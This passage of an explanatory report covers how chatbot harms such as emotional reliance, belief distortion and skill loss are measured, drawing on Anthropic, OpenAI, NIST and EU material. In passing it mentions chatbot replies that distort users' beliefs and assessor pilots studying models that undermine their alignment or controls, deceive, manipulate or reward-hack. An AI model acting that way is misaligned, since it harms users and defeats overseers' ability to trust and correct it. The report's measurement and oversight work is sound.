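| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million as a conservative estimate of a large chatbot's daily conversations. The last column assumes that Claude's rates apply to that chatbot, but they may not, because products differ in behaviour and users.

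The overall rates also depend on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. If many more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier was good enough to find patterns but not to give precise rates. Its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations.

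### A small percentage of 800 million people

OpenAI has published similar estimates for ChatGPT, but it counted people instead of conversations. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
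|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The rates also depend on whether they count messages or users. Signs of attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages, a fifth of the share of users who showed them, and a company that wanted to look good could report only the smaller number.

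OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a lot, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, or 999 people. It would report 1,899 cases, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of those people would not be in crisis.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs of attachment every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people do each week. Long dependence in a few people and short episodes in many call for different responses, and a developer could tell which is happening by following the same accounts over time.

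None of these figures show that ChatGPT caused the distress. People already in crisis may write to a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

### What logs cannot show

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so a user who took bad advice, regretted it and never came back would not be counted as a case of actual harm. The true number of cases is probably higher. Like test transcripts, conversation logs leave out everyone outside the conversation.

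The study's definition deliberately leaves out most skill loss. It counts a lost skill only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS would not count. A low rate in the study is therefore not evidence that users are keeping their skills.

Users' own ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. A developer that monitored only satisfaction might notice the messages users regretted, but it would count the conversations in which users adopted false beliefs as successful.

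Ratings can influence training because developers guide what a new model learns with preference models, which predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues had a preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices did not change the rate of distorting answers much, so training on its preferences would probably not have corrected the problem.

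### Watching people use an application

In a field test, evaluators give people a task, watch them use the AI and then ask them about it. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme of the standards institute NIST, combines field tests with two better-known methods. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. Learning about a TV series without spoilers stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning a meal around someone's diet stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as bias, and planning a trip stood in for the risk of confident falsehoods.

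Each task had three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent the application a fixed set of prompts. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rules. Field testers used it as they might at home, then answered questions such as whether they trusted it and would take the trip it recommended. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and NIST (2025) combined their labels with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

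| Example application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each row, the overall score equals the highest of the three. NIST says scores for different applications can't be compared, but the order of the methods within each row is informative. Fixed prompts made the trip planner and the TV guide look safer than field testing did, and made the meal planner look much riskier. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since field scores, unlike fixed-prompt scores, include testers' opinions.

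Even with these simple tasks, annotators could not tell in 111 of 741 cases whether an application had broken its rules.

Each session paired one person with one application, so the pilot measured none of the four main harms. Its method could cover some of them if the same people came back over several months. In September 2026, NIST published a manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST has also drafted a broader framework called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and goals. NIST (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 6 October. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that a separate NIST testbed starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety, which are not closely related to jobs, skills or loneliness.

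### Starting from the people affected

CIRCLE, a framework from February 2026, has the people around a system choose the risks, whereas NIST chose them in ARIA's pilot. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027, the date of the conference volume) illustrates the framework's six stages with a school that is considering a chatbot.

1. **Contextualize.** School leaders, teachers and the community state their concerns. Here, they worry that teachers and pupils will defer to the chatbot.
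2. **Identify.** Evaluators turn the worry into something they can observe, such as whether teachers still review material before using it, and choose their methods.
3. **Represent.** They run trials with varied participants, including people who don't normally use AI.
4. **Compare.** They connect chatbot transcripts, quiz results and records of how often teachers check quizzes written by AI.
5. **Learn.** They discuss the findings with the school and write them up in plain language.
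6. **Extend.** They keep monitoring pupils, classrooms, schools and the district, and return to the first stage when conditions change.

Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, so a reader can trace a number in the final report back to somebody's concern. Schwartz and colleagues report no results from a real school. They acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. The choice of participants also limits what the process can find. A school's meeting would probably not include the workers who labelled the chatbot's training data, so those workers' conditions would come up only if someone else raised them.

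Interviews can also help after a system is in use. Impact assessments usually estimate effects in advance, but *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit designed for outsiders to carry out on a project that is already running. The audit is mainly for projects that claim to use AI for the public good.

The auditor first adapts the interview questions to the project. The interviews then cover who governs the project, how it is supposed to achieve its aim, what model and data it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. The auditor rates the results against a catalogue of criteria and turns them into an overview that the public can debate. The audit does not award a label or check legal compliance.

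Suppose a city says that its AI traffic lights cut emissions. An auditor could ask the people who run the project how shorter waits at junctions lower emissions, who measured the change, and whether ordinary timers would have worked as well. Interviews are a good way to find out that nobody measured an effect. They are weaker evidence of the effect's size, because the people interviewed may want the project to look successful, so the auditor should also ask for records.

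### Working out what caused a change

Trends like the one in Anthropic's data can easily mislead. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The new models may have contributed, but the rise took months. People also talked more about risky subjects, although the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to reveal their problems. As models made fewer simple mistakes, people may also have submitted fewer complaints about them, which would make other conversations a larger share of the total. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

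Comparing users with non-users would not solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways and AI can also affect non-users. For example, a non-user may see less of a friend who uses AI.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | The effect of a new feature while some users don't have it | Effects that appear after everyone has it |
| Outage | What people can do when the tool suddenly stops | Slow changes, and effects of outages at unusual times |
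| Shared data across firms | A person's total use, and rare harms across products | Whether the products caused the harm |

Suppose a developer gives its chatbot a long-term memory in randomly chosen regions in January and everywhere else in July. By June, the share of users with signs of emotional reliance has risen from 0.15% to 0.21% in the regions with memory and from 0.15% to 0.18% in the others. A before-and-after comparison in the regions with memory would attribute the full rise of 0.06 percentage points to the feature. Subtracting the 0.03-point rise in the other regions leaves an estimated effect of 0.03 points.

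From July, every region has the feature, so the developer can't use the comparison to measure harm that takes a year to develop. Some people in the later regions may already have been using a rival chatbot with a memory, which would make the effect look too small. The comparison also measures only the effect of the memory feature, so it misses any reliance on the chatbot that lonely people may have developed long before the feature was added.

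Outages have given useful evidence about customer-support workers, who kept some of their speed when their AI assistant failed. They are less useful for studying relationships. If a chatbot is down for a morning, its users might call a friend or open a competing app, but an evaluator couldn't learn much from either about how the past year of use had affected them.

Sharing data between companies would reveal heavy use that is spread across several products. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day with each of three chatbots looks like a moderate user to each company but spends two hours a day talking to AI. Combined records would also reveal rare harms sooner, but they would not show whether a companion app makes people lonely or lonely people choose it. Linking the records would require consent and a trusted body to hold them, because people tell chatbots very private things.

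How precisely an evaluator must trace a harm to its cause depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A government planning support for displaced workers needs to know the effect of AI as a whole, while a developer deciding whether to keep a feature needs to know the effect of that feature.

### Who should do the work

No single group has both the access and the independence for all four harms.

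| Who | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Conversations, product changes and their own experiments | Users' lives outside the product, rivals' data, and a reason to publish bad news |
| Embedded assessors | Internal models and tests, within an agreed scope | A mandate to study social harms |
| Statistical agencies | Jobs, pay and health across a population | Records of which AI products people use |
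| Independent researchers | Volunteers over time, and workers' own accounts | Usage logs and steady funding |

#### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the pilot's subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

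Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

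The announced subjects include none of the four main harms. Manipulation is the subject closest to long-term effects on users, but Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for manipulation rather than what happened to users.

Critics have focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,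 2026).

Better access would help with the questions already in scope, but Slack messages won't show whether a labeller in Nairobi received overtime pay or whether a junior programmer can find a bug without AI. Covering those harms would require a wider mandate and different specialists.

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about loneliness, which nobody can exploit and which users might want to know about immediately.

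Companies currently evaluate their own models or choose the outsiders who do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers, though the body would also need the power to obtain developers' data.

#### What drug-safety monitoring can teach

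Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. They rarely know how many cases went unreported, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. The same method would work for chatbots. If delusions were mentioned in 30 of 600 reports about one chatbot (5%) and 40 of 4,000 reports about other chatbots (1%), the fivefold difference would be a reason to investigate. It wouldn't measure risk, because a single news story could have prompted most of the 30 reports.

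Such reports work best for unusual harms. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common enough in older patients that a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. Loneliness and unemployment are also common, so individual complaints are unlikely to reveal whether AI is adding to them.

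The US drug regulator can also analyse health records without collecting them in one place. Through its Sentinel system, it sends the same query to insurers and health-care organisations, which run it on their own records and return summary results. A public body could similarly send every large developer the same definition of emotional reliance and the same classifier. The results would be comparable, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures. Sharma and colleagues have already published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can use them.

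The comparison with drugs has limits. A chatbot can change overnight, unlike a pill's ingredients, and nobody records how much a patient uses AI the way doctors record what they prescribe.

### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to keep gathering evidence after release about whether their models' systemic risks are still acceptable. It suggests methods such as user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models for this purpose, with some exceptions. If a model is involved in a death, the signatory must report it to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

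The duty covers only the systemic risks that a provider has identified, so a provider that considered public mental health and rejected it as a systemic risk need not monitor it under this rule. Evaluators get access to the model but not to users' conversations, so they can't measure how dependence develops over months. Incident reports suit events with a date, such as a suicide, but not a profession's gradual loss of diagnostic skill, which has no date on which the deadline could start.

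Reports to the AI Office don't have to be public either, so a regulator could see a pattern across several companies that a hospital choosing a chatbot wouldn't know about.

### From a finding to a decision

OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is a rare case where monitoring clearly changed testing. In October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra still includes the emotional reliance test for teenagers. OpenAI has also published the share of difficult conversations in which two versions of GPT-5 met its standards.

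| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI also changed the product by sending sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take a break. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real conversations.

These results describe the model's replies, not whether fewer people became dependent on ChatGPT. The clinicians who judged the replies also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI could repeat its estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, but it warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change. Running the old and new detectors together for a few weeks would solve much of that problem.

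Later changes address risks that build up gradually. OpenAI introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs spread across messages, though these cover only self-harm and harm to others. In an update on its mental health work, OpenAI described tests that simulate long conversations and reported that a court had brought several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Lawsuits are a slow way to learn about a product, but a court can order a company to hand over records that it could refuse to give researchers.

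A developer could also release a new model to a random 1% of users first, and extend the release only if signs of emotional reliance stayed below a limit set in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% in the share of users showing these signs, it would need about 110,000 people with the new model and as many with the old one. A developer with 800 million weekly users would have enough people, since 1% is 8 million, but a two-week trial release can't reveal an effect that takes six months to appear. The developer could therefore commit to changing or withdrawing the model if later results crossed the limit.

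For the other harms, the person who can act is often someone else.

| Finding | Who can act | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance rises faster among users with a new feature | The developer | The feature, or the pace of its release |
| Labellers earn less than a supplier promised | The developer, as the buyer | The price, the contract and audits of payslips |
| Programmers find fewer faults unaided after a year with AI | Their employer | Training, and regular work without the assistant |
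| Junior hiring falls where firms automate junior tasks | The government | Support for apprenticeships and displaced workers |

Each of these people needs the evidence in a form they can use. An employer can test its own programmers, but a labour ministry depends on developers' records, and this dependence is the strongest argument for requiring developers to disclose them.

To be useful, a law requiring developers to report the rate of emotional reliance would have to specify the definition, the period and the denominator. Otherwise, one company could count people and another messages. The law would also have to require each developer to publish how often its detector is wrong, and it should require separate results for the heaviest users.
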